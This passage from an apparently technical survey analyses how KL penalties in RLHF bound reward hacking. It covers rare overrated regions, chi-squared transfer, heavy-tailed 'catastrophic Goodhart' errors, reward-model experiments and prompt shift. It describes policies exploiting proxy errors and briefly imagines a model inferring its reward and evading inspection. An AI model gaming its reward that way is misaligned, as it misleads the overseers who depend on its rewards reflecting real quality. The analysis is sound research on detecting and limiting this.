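Lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles ln(1/p) and halves this limit. To hold q to 1% when d is 1 nat, p has to be near 10⁻⁴⁶. Once d reaches ln(1/p), the constraint allows a policy that gives only responses in S. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task, this holds for any region with a reference probability above 0.000045, and at 6 nats for any above 0.0025.

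A single long response can easily have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶. A string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.35, is about that rare. But a reward model that overrates one string will usually overrate a whole kind of response, such as answers in a certain tone or format. The bound depends on the total probability of that kind of response, which is far higher.

### Small average error instead of a rare region

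Real reward models are slightly wrong in many places, so a sharp boundary around S is artificial. The argument extends to any error whose absolute value never exceeds M. Let ε be the average of |e| under π0. Garivier and colleagues prove that for any quantity Z between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least kl(E₁[Z]‖E₂[Z]), where E₁ and E₂ are the averages of Z under the two. With Z = |e|/M, this becomes

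kl( E_π[|e|]/M ‖ ε/M ) ≤ d.

Their proof turns Z into a yes-or-no event. For each response, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the response as a "yes" if the number is at most Z. A response with Z = 0.3 is a "yes" 30% of the time, so the overall probability of a "yes" is the average of Z. Since the random number has the same distribution under both policies, it adds nothing to the KL divergence, and the bound for yes-or-no events applies.

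The table therefore applies with ε/M in place of p and E_π[|e|]/M in place of q. Suppose the reward model is extremely accurate, with errors that never exceed 1 and average 0.001 on the reference policy's responses. At 1 nat, the average error under the trained policy can still reach 0.22. If the proxy reward has not fallen, true reward can have fallen by at most 0.22 plus ε. The bound is vacuous at any budget above 6.9 nats.

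No measurement could establish the accuracy that a strong guarantee needs. If people grade n responses from π0 and find no reward errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million graded responses, and even then the trained policy could give wrongly rewarded responses up to 9.5% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Average accuracy on π0's responses, however high, cannot by itself make the bound reassuringly low at the KL values that training usually reaches.

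The sub-Gaussian bound also shrinks only logarithmically as p falls. When M = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the error has a standard deviation of only 0.001 under π0, but the smallest σ for which it is sub-Gaussian is 0.19, by the Kearns–Saul inequality. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, this bounds the gap at 0.27. The yes-or-no bound is 0.095, nearly three times tighter, because it uses the error's exact distribution.

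### A threshold in the optimal policy

No policy within the budget can do worse than q, and the optimal policy for the penalized objective does exactly that badly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, writes the formula for π_β as a ratio in which the odds between two outputs equal their odds under the reference policy times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in proxy reward. The paper uses this to show that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and the proxy ranks them wrongly, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often. If the overrated output is rare under the reference policy, exp(Δ/β) must be large enough to offset its low starting odds, and the output becomes common abruptly as β falls.

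Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.5 each. Responses in S have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 2, which is 1.5 more than it gives ordinary responses. With p = 10⁻⁶, the optimal policy changes with β as follows.

| β | Responses in S | Expected true reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18% | 0.499 | 0.012 | 3.3 |
| 0.15 | 2.2% | 0.489 | 0.19 | 464 |
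| 0.12 | 21% | 0.394 | 2.4 | 44,800 |
| 0.10 | 77% | 0.117 | 10.0 | 586,000 |

At β = 0.2 the error has almost no effect. Halving β to 0.1 multiplies the odds of S by exp(7.5), or about 1,800, and most responses become worthless. S reaches half of all responses when β·ln(1/p) equals the excess proxy reward, here at β = 0.109. Each policy in the table also attains the limit on q for its KL, because π_β multiplies the probability of every response in S by the same factor. The optimizer shifts probability toward the responses that add the most proxy reward per nat of KL, which in this example are the ones in S, where the reward is wrong.

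The threshold falls as β falls. For a region with p = 10⁻⁶, an excess of 1.4 is enough for the region to make up half of all responses at β = 0.1. At β = 0.03, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, an excess of 0.41 is enough.

A fixed penalty gives a guarantee with a similar threshold. Under π0, the average of exp(e/β) is at most 1 + p·exp(M/β). Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that if the training objective has not fallen below its starting value, then

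true-reward loss ≤ β·ln( 1 + p·exp(M/β) ).

In the example, M is 2, so the loss is at most 0.004 at β = 0.2 and 0.07 at β = 0.15. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.62, which exceeds the largest possible loss relative to the reference policy, 0.5. The guarantee is strong when β is well above M/ln(1/p), which is 0.145 here, and weakens quickly below that. A developer who knew M and p could choose β accordingly. In practice neither is known, although a rough estimate of p is still useful because the threshold depends on p only through its logarithm.

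The example also overstates how easily S comes to dominate, because it gives all ordinary responses the same score. When two kinds of response have equal proxy reward, their relative odds stay the same as under π0 at every β. If 1% of π0's responses had also scored 2, they would remain 10,000 times as likely as those in S, however weak the penalty. A rare region becomes more likely than a more common alternative only if its proxy reward is higher by more than β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under π0. At β = 0.1, a region with probability 10⁻⁶ needs a reward more than 0.92 higher than that of responses with probability 10⁻². Moderate errors on very rare responses are therefore harmless when good ordinary responses score nearly as well.

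Training may also never sample a response from S. An algorithm that learns from its own samples can't reinforce a response before drawing it. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two million samples, which would include only about two responses from S if the policy stayed at π0. This delay can matter a lot in practice, but it comes from sampling, not the KL constraint. It also shrinks if training on ordinary responses makes those in S more likely, which is plausible when a single network produces both.

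### The divergence that carries accuracy over

Accuracy on π0's responses does transfer to another policy if one measures the distance between the policies differently. With w again standing for the density ratio π/π0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[e] = E_π0[w·e] ≤ √E_π0[w²] · √E_π0[e²] = √(1 + χ²) · √E_π0[e²].

The last step uses the definition of the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_π0[w²] − 1. The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the distribution that produced the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove this bound for learned rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that χ² is finite and that π gives only responses that the training distribution can also give. The bound does not require a cap M on the error, and χ² determines how much the training error can grow when the policy moves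 to responses that were rare in the reward data.

In the threshold example the bound is nearly exact. The root-mean-square error is 2·√10⁻⁶, or 0.002, which would look excellent in any evaluation. At β = 0.1, √(1 + χ²) is 766, so the bound on the average error is 1.53. The actual value is 2 × 0.766, also 1.53. At β = 0.2 the bound is 0.0041 and the actual value is 0.0036. Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the density ratio w is proportional to the size of the error. This almost holds at β = 0.1, where w is about 766,000 on S and 0.23 everywhere else.

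Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels usually don't reveal the root-mean-square error. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using the difference in reward between a response from π and one from π0, which cancels any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. They show that if the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one and their rewards are bounded, the mean squared error of these differences after fitting to n comparisons falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The error that carries over to π therefore scales as √((1 + χ²)/n), up to a constant that can be large. Keeping that error fixed requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to 1 + χ². The policy at β = 0.1 in the example would need several hundred thousand times as many labels as a policy that stays at π0.

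A KL budget does not limit this factor. A rare region contributes about q·ln(q/p) to the KL divergence but q²/p to χ². If the probability of a response in S is 10⁻¹² under π0 and 10⁻³ under the trained policy, KL is 0.02 nats and χ² is a million. The policies that reach the limit for d = 1 have a χ² of 48 when p is 10⁻³, about 9,000 when it is 10⁻⁶, and 1.8 billion when it is 10⁻¹². Huang and colleagues relate this to the density ratios of the optimal policy, which can grow exponentially in 1/β. A small χ² does guarantee a small KL, which is why some methods penalize χ² directly. For yes-or-no events, *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* states that kl(q‖p) is at most χ², which in that case equals (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and Huang and colleagues give a similar inequality for whole policies.

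The loss can be small even when χ² is large. With M fixed, the root-mean-square error M·√p shrinks as fast as √χ² grows, and the average error stays below M·q. But knowing only the root-mean-square error does not give a developer a limit on M. Suppose that error is 0.01 and all of it comes from S. The error on S is then 0.01/√p, which is 10 when p is 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 when p is 10⁻¹². At a KL of 1 nat, the trained policy's average error can reach 0.95 in the first case and 426 in the second. The KL bound therefore depends on the cap M, and Kwa and colleagues prove that no KL budget can replace that cap when errors are heavy-tailed.

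### Why preference data leaves these errors in place

Labelers can correct the reward model only on responses they see. The 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected involve at most 129,664 summaries. If the reference policy had written all of them, a kind of summary with probability 10⁻⁶ would have had at least an 88% chance of never appearing. The reward model would still score such summaries, but only by generalizing from others, and held-out comparisons from the same source would almost never test those scores.

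Huang and colleagues construct an example with one prompt, four possible responses and a dataset of n labeled comparisons. The reference model π0 gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and otherwise gives a fourth response, also worth 0. There are two candidate reward functions, which differ only in which rare response is worth 1. For large n, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. Both candidates then fit the labels equally well, and training may select the wrong one.

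With n = 10,000 and the wrong reward function, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still gives the safe response 98% of the time, and true reward rises from 0.25 to 0.49. At β = 0.05, it gives the overrated rare response 69% of the time, and true reward drops to 0.16 while proxy reward rises to 0.84. The two responses are equally likely at β = 1/(2·ln n), or 0.054, which is the threshold formula with an excess of 0.5. A moderate penalty works well here, so this case alone does not show that KL regularization must fail. Huang and colleagues show this with a more elaborate construction, in which every β either lets the reward error dominate or keeps the policy too close to π0.

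A single comparison can do more harm than none. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzes three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins a comparison with probability 0.73. A thousand comparisons are enough to estimate the difference between the first two rewards quite precisely. But the third response has a 0.27 probability of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the reward model can always reduce its loss by raising the third response's score further, because the predicted probability that it wins approaches 1 but never reaches it. A reward model that assigns each response its own score and trains to convergence therefore sends the third response's score to infinity.

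A larger dataset does not remove the problem, because a response can always be rare enough to appear in only one comparison. For a fixed distribution of comparisons, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the data grow. But for every dataset size n above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which each comparison involves the third response with probability 1/n. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and in that case the chance that the worse response is preferred is more than 0.26. So with probability at least 0.09, the reward model's loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily high, and a policy that maximizes the proxy without any KL penalty loses all the available true reward.

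Developers don't usually train reward models to convergence, and the analysis suggests why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step over the data changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response has about 460 more wins than losses, and the third has at most one more. A single lucky win therefore can't put the third response above the first, but it does put it above the second, which is equally bad and lost most of its many comparisons. After this step, the scores reflect how often labelers compared a response as well as how good it is, and they can still be far from the true rewards.

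Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which lets training continue while giving rare comparisons less influence. After each pass over the data, it replaces each label with a weighted average of that label and the reward model's current prediction. For a pair that labelers compared often, the scores settle near the observed win rate before the labels change much. For a pair they compared once, the label drifts towards fifty-fifty before the scores move far, so the scores stay close to their initial values. In terms of the threshold, smoothing reduces the excess proxy reward of S, so the KL penalty has less to offset.

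Zhu and colleagues first tested this on problems with 10 and 20 responses and 60 comparisons. When they allowed a large KL, the smoothed reward led to the best response, while the ordinary reward led to overoptimization. They ran only one random seed, and their reference policy gave all responses equal probability, so the wrongly scored response was rare in the comparisons but not under π0. Limiting KL could hardly have helped, since moving all probability to one of 20 equally likely responses gives a KL of only 3.0 nats. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on dialogue comparisons, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, policies trained on the ordinary reward began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed reward kept improving.

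The method depends on stopping in time. When each response has a separate score, Zhu and colleagues prove that the scores stop changing only when they are all equal, so smoothing that runs long enough erases everything learned from the labels. Their analysis of rare comparisons also assumes equal starting scores. In a neural network, the score of a rarely compared response depends on what the network has learned from similar responses, and it can be high before any labeler has seen the response. Smoothing addresses random variation in the labels, but Zhu and colleagues note that systematic bias may also contribute to overoptimization, and giving more weight to frequent comparisons would not correct that bias.

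## What if the rare errors are also very large?

The bounds for rare errors assumed that no error is larger than a cap M. Without a cap, errors can grow faster than they become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that in that case no KL budget, however small, limits the average error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

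### How the average error rises while KL falls

Let p be the probability that a response from the reference policy π0 has an error above some threshold t. The proof of their Theorem 1 constructs a new policy for which this probability is c/t, for any c we choose. As in the worst case for bounded errors, the new policy multiplies the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor and those of all other responses by another.

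The average error rises by the probability moved, times the difference between the average errors of the two groups:

rise = (c/t − p) · (average error above t − average error up to t).

We can shift the errors so that their average under π0 is zero. Then the errors above the threshold average more than t and the rest average less than zero, so the rise is more than c − t·p. If the average error under π0 is finite, t·p goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

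The KL divergence of the new policy is kl(c/t‖p), which is at most (c/t)·ln(1/p) once c/t exceeds p. For a heavy-tailed error, p falls more slowly than any exponential, so for any positive a, p is above exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/p) is below a·t, and the KL is below a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero as t grows, while the average error stays raised by about c or more.

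Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. Under π0 this error has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and only one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. The table uses c = 10. Its last column gives the largest possible gain at the same KL for a normally distributed error with σ = 1, which is √(2d) by the sub-Gaussian bound.

| Threshold t | Responses above t, new policy | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | Largest rise for a normal error |
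|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 10³ | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.00029 | 0.024 |
| 10⁹ | 0.000001% | 15.0 | 0.0000004 | 0.0009 |

The rise is about 15 instead of 10 because errors above t average 1.5 times t. A larger c gives a larger rise: with c = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, the average error rises by 1,500 at a KL of 0.00005 nats. As t increases, the KL divergence shrinks but the chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows. With c = 10, χ² grows from 100,000 at t = 10³ to 100 million at t = 10⁶, so a limit on it would have excluded these policies.

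An exponential tail is the dividing line because of how much average error each nat of KL divergence can add. Suppose responses with error above t have probability p under the reference policy. Raising that to a small probability q uses at most q·ln(1/p) nats and adds roughly q·t to the average error, so each nat adds at least about t/ln(1/p). If p = exp(−t), this ratio is 1 at every threshold. For a normal error it shrinks as t grows, so shifting probability to extreme errors adds little error per nat. For the tail t⁻³ it is 48 at t = 10³ and 24,000 at t = 10⁶. The ratio also grows without limit for some tails lighter than a power law, such as p = exp(−√t).

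### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but RLHF penalises a divergence between distributions of text. In Theorem 3, Kwa and colleagues apply the same construction to whole responses, changing the probability of each by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward. Responses with the same reward keep their relative odds, so the KL between the new and original policies equals the KL between their reward distributions. A language model can produce the new distribution token by token by giving each possible next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far.

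Theorem 3 assumes, as in ordinary RLHF, that the model alone determines the text after the prompt and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A model that uses outside tools also receives text it didn't generate, so the theorem as stated does not cover that case.

Corollary 1 assumes that the true reward is light-tailed under π0. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence from π0 approaches zero while their proxy reward grows without limit. Their true reward approaches a value no higher than that of π0, because a light-tailed reward can't increase much when the KL divergence is tiny.

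This outcome is less catastrophic for true reward than its name suggests. In the example, the policy with t = 10⁶ differs from π0 in about one response in 100,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected true reward can be at most about 0.00001 lower than π0's. The loss guarantee from Pinsker's inequality doesn't depend on the proxy, so it still holds when errors are heavy-tailed. The gap guarantee, however, fails at every budget. Regret guarantees that depend on it also fail, because a developer who looks for the highest proxy reward within the budget may get a policy that is no better than π0.

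True reward can fall a lot at a tiny KL only if it has a heavy lower tail, meaning that π0 very occasionally gives responses whose harm has no practical limit. Suppose X has the tail t⁻³, the true reward is −X and the error is 2X. The reward model's score is then X, which is higher for more harmful responses. The policy with t = 10⁶ raises proxy reward by 15 and lowers true reward by 15, at a KL of 0.0003 nats.

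### What independence between error and true reward would add

Light tails alone rule out an unlimited gap at a finite budget. In Theorem 4, Kwa and colleagues give conditions under which optimizing the proxy also improves the true reward without limit, so that the true reward of the optimal policy π_β goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The error and the true reward must both be light-tailed, and the true reward must have no upper limit. They say in their discussion that the error and the true reward must also be independent under π0, but the theorem as printed omits this condition.

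Independence matters because π_β multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β). If e is independent of r*, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels, and the distribution of true reward under π_β is the same as if training had used r* with the same β. Average true reward therefore can't fall below that of π0 at any β, provided the exponential averages are finite. They are finite for every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential.

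An independent error still wastes part of the KL budget. If the true reward r* and the error e are normal with variances 1 and 3, the optimal policy gains half as much true reward as it would at the same KL without the error.

The conclusion of Theorem 4 can fail if the error e is not independent of the true reward r*. Let r* have a standard normal distribution and let e = −2r*, so that the proxy reward is r̂ = −r*. All three quantities are light-tailed, but the proxy ranks responses in reverse, and the optimal policy lowers expected true reward by 1/β. At β = 1, the loss is 1 and the KL divergence is only half a nat.

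A real reward model is not that perverse, but replacing independence with the weaker condition that the proxy is unbiased does not guarantee that true reward keeps rising. Unbiased here means that the error averages zero among responses of any given true quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample, using a simpler model of optimization that keeps only the responses with proxy reward above a threshold t. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As t rises, nearly all the responses that pass are mediocre ones, with true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error, because a normal variable with a standard deviation of 2 reaches high values far more often than one with a standard deviation of 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0. It is actually 1, because the mediocre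 responses with the highest true reward need the smallest error to pass. Either way, the limit is finite, whereas with independent errors the average would grow without bound.

With a small change to the counterexample, optimizing under the KL penalty can push true reward below its starting value. The change is to put the noisy errors on responses with a true reward between −2 and −1 and leave the others exact. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL of 0.65 nats, and true reward rises from 0 to 0.72. At β = 0.5, the KL is 8.0 nats, 80% of responses come from the noisy group, and true reward falls to −0.60. This happens even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed, and RLHF runs commonly reach a KL of this size. Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and true reward to explain why other researchers measured falling true reward even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.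 They suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features that people dislike.

Tails are also central in work on Goodhart's law outside RLHF. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal (Corollary 1), from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies.

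*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and concludes that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed. The reversed proxy, with e = −2r*, shows that this conclusion can't extend to every kind of dependence under a KL penalty.

A heavy-tailed error can make strong selection useless even when the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove this for selecting responses whose true reward plus error exceeds a threshold, provided the error's tail is regular enough and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the average under π0. If the error has the tail t⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, a response with a true reward of 2 is only 0.6% more likely to pass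 than one with a true reward of 0, because nearly every response that passes has an enormous error. With a standard normal error and a threshold of just 10, it would be about 80 million times more likely to pass. This kind of selection involves no KL penalty, so the problem is not specific to KL. If the true reward is also heavy-tailed, strong selection mostly favors whichever of the two has the heavier tail.

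### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems show that policies with a tiny KL and an enormous proxy reward exist, but not that an optimizer will reach one. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the normalizing sum Z in the formula for π_β is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think KL and proxy reward are more likely to both grow without limit than KL is to go to zero. If both grow, true reward might grow as well.

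They are more pessimistic about training that caps KL or steers it towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They describe a policy that can change three things: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once proxy reward is high, giving up some quality reduces proxy reward far less than exploiting errors less often does. In the example with the tail t⁻³, at t = 10⁶, a nat of KL used on errors adds about 50,000 units of proxy reward. If true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and 10 nats already go to quality, another nat used on quality adds about 0.2. An ideal optimizer would therefore use almost all the allowed KL on errors and leave true reward near its starting value.

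Training would also have to sample such responses first. In two million samples from π0, the largest error with this tail would typically be around 140, and an error above 10⁶ would appear once in 10¹⁸ samples. Training would have to reach the extreme errors through smaller ones, which is possible only if the small and large errors have something in common.

This also gives developers a chance to notice the errors. Rare responses with rewards high enough to change the policy will stand out in the training logs, and reading the highest-scoring responses should show what went wrong. This defense would fail if a model inferred how its reward is computed and produced an extreme response it had never generated in training, or if the search for high rewards happened where people cannot inspect it. Both are speculative for now. Checking the finished model is harder, because a policy that exploits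 an error once in 100,000 responses looks just like π0 in an ordinary sample.

Kwa and colleagues ran a small test in which they used PPO to train a model with one billion parameters. They used a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded 10⁹.

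So training can find a heavy-tailed error despite a KL target. But this error was unusually easy to find, since almost every English text contains "the" and each extra use raised the score. The resulting policy was also easy to detect, while the policies in the proof are nearly undetectable. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

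They also simulated best-of-n, drawing true reward and error independently from chosen distributions and raising n from 1 to 65,536. With a normal error, the true reward of the selected sample rose throughout. They then combined three moderately heavy-tailed errors with two distributions of true reward. True reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 (a KL of 3.6 to 5.9 nats) in five of the six combinations, and near the end of the range in the sixth. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, selection never noticeably improved true reward. The declines appeared at ordinary KL values even though typical errors were only half the size of typical differences in true reward.

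In a larger experiment, reported in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tails of a learned reward heavier by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This never changes which of two responses scores higher, so testing the reward model's accuracy on comparisons would not detect it. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from π0, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The result supports the claim that tails matter even when the ranking of responses stays the same, although the heavy tails were again artificial.

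### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Strictly, no language model's reward can be heavy-tailed, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many responses. There is therefore a largest reward, and the limit t → ∞ in the proof cannot be reached. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A high maximum changes little. For instance, if the errors in the example stopped at 2,000, the policy with t = 10³ would still raise the average error by about 13 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. In the PPO test, the proxy reward passed 10⁹ even though responses could not exceed 256 tokens.

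Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. With Starling, they also scored 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores were close to a normal distribution, and so were Starling's scores on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than normal and an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Since a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens, they concluded that Starling's reward is probably light-tailed under a realistic policy. They didn't measure the error, which is the difference between the model's reward and the true reward, but it is also light-tailed if both rewards are.

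Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so another experiment searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using an optimization method originally designed to find text that defeats a model's safety training. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama is about −1,340.

Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and gives this sequence 1% of the time. Its KL is 0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. They report that its average reward is 0.0257 higher than Llama's, but they print the calculation as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.0190. The reported figure matches 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329), so Llama's average reward was probably −0.3329 and the printed calculation omitted its minus sign.

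The conclusion is the same with either number. The same KL divergence of 13.35 nats would let a policy always give a response from the best-scoring one in 630,000. The threshold formula for rare errors implies that the sequence would become common only at a β near 0.002. This is reassuring about that one string, but a family of overrated strings could have a far higher total probability, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

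Later work adds little direct evidence on this question. Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They also trained a policy to attack a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by passing it raw token sequences that need not form sensible text. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. That doesn't establish a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 1, because an exponential tail is also heavier than normal. The rewards were also measured under the trained policy, while the theorem depends on the tail under π0. But the experiment shows that a reward model can give abnormally high scores to text that ordinary sampling would miss.

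Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate how heavy the tail of the reward distribution is for each prompt, but they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A heavy tail in their sense means many responses score close to the maximum, so their estimates don't apply to errors of unlimited size.

Estimates of tails are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of the scores a toxicity classifier gave to the output of four language models. The index is 1/3 for the tail t⁻³ and 0 for an exponential tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Raw toxicity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, gave indices of 0.9 or more, but converting the scores to an unbounded scale brought the estimates to around zero or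 below.

Zhou notes that the distortion from bounded scores does not affect the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who used unbounded rewards. Zhou considers their finding of light tails consistent with the corrected results, but points out that they did not fit a parametric model of the tail or test how stable its estimated shape was.

Even a careful estimate could not rule out a heavy tail. The top 5% of 16,000 generated texts gives 800 scores, and by the formula that Zhou uses, an index near zero estimated from that many scores has a margin of error of about 0.07. A tail of t⁻²⁰ has an index of 0.05, which is within that margin, and it is heavy enough for Theorem 1 to apply. The lognormal distribution and the tail exp(−√t) are also heavy enough, and both have an index of exactly zero. Comparing the scores directly with an exponential distribution, as Kwa and colleagues also did, helps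 to exclude such cases, but only over the range that the sample covers. If one response in a million had a huge error, a sample of 16,000 would have a 98% chance of containing none.

The evidence therefore suggests that the reward models people have tested are light-tailed in ordinary use, but it doesn't establish the tail condition that a guarantee needs. Other sources of reward could have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks and whose reward is its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping the reward to make it light-tailed would give the agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

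## Does the bound survive a change of prompts, of reward data or of the way KL is measured?

The bounds so far measure reward error on responses from the reference policy π0, measure drift from that same policy, and average both over one set of prompts. A real system can involve three different distributions. The reward data consist of the prompts and responses that labelers compared, and Tang and colleagues note that developers usually collect those responses from a mixture of models. RLHF training has its own prompts and a single reference policy π0. In deployment, the trained policy π answers users' prompts.

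### Distance from the reward data

Write μ for the policy, or mixture of policies, whose responses labelers compared. For any prompt, the trained policy's divergence from μ splits into two parts:

KL(π‖μ) = KL(π‖π0) + E_π[ ln(π0/μ) ].

The KL constraint limits only the first part. The second part is large if π favors responses that π0 gives much more often than μ does. A small KL(π0‖μ) doesn't prevent this, because it averages log(π0/μ) over π0's responses instead of π's.

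Suppose π0 uses a certain answer format once in 1,000 responses and μ uses it once in 10¹². KL(π0‖μ) is only 0.02 nats. By the earlier bound for rare regions, a policy 1 nat from π0 can use the format 22% of the time. That policy is 5.6 nats from μ, and its χ² divergence from μ, which determines how well average accuracy on the reward data carries over to the policy, is about 50 billion. Even if the policy stays at π0, one response in 1,000 has a format that labelers have almost certainly never seen.

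Unlike a true distance, KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which a trusted policy never takes a certain action, π0 takes it with a tiny probability, and π is identical to π0. Both π and the trusted policy are then very close to π0, but the KL of π from the trusted policy is infinite.

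Bounding the ratio π0/μ repairs the argument. If π0 gives no response more than K times as often as μ does, the second part is at most ln K, so KL(π‖μ) is at most d + ln K. With K = 1,000, this adds 6.9 nats to the bound. Collecting the comparisons from π0 reduces K to 1.

When μ differs from π0, the loss bounds that depend only on r* are unaffected. The gap bounds also remain true, because their conditions concern the error under π0, but accuracy on the reward data is no longer evidence that those conditions hold.

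### When the prompts change

Let ρ be the distribution of training prompts, ρ′ the distribution of deployment prompts, and KL(x) the divergence of π from π0 on prompt x. Reweighting the training average gives the deployment average:

E_ρ′[KL(x)] = E_ρ[ (ρ′(x)/ρ(x))·KL(x) ] ≤ V·E_ρ[KL(x)],

where V is the largest value of ρ′(x)/ρ(x). The inequality holds because KL(x) is never negative.

Suppose training leaves π unchanged on 99.9% of prompts but moves it by 1,000 nats on the other 0.1%, or 1 nat per token for a 1,000-token answer. The average KL over training prompts is then 1 nat. If the prompts where π moved make up 10% of deployment, V is 100 and the average KL in deployment is 100 nats, exactly the limit.

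The average KL is a poor measure of potential harm here. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in expected reward is at most 0.001 on the training prompts and 0.1 in deployment, because π is unchanged on all other prompts. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the average KL gives a bound of 0.71 for training and no useful bound for deployment. A developer who records KL for each prompt can therefore prove much tighter bounds than one who records only the average.

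No such inequality holds for true reward, because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. If true reward rises by 0.01 on the common prompts and falls by 1 on the rare ones, the average rises by 0.009 in training but falls by 0.091 when rare prompts make up 10% of the total. Reward hacking can therefore appear in deployment even if the policy has not changed since it passed evaluation.

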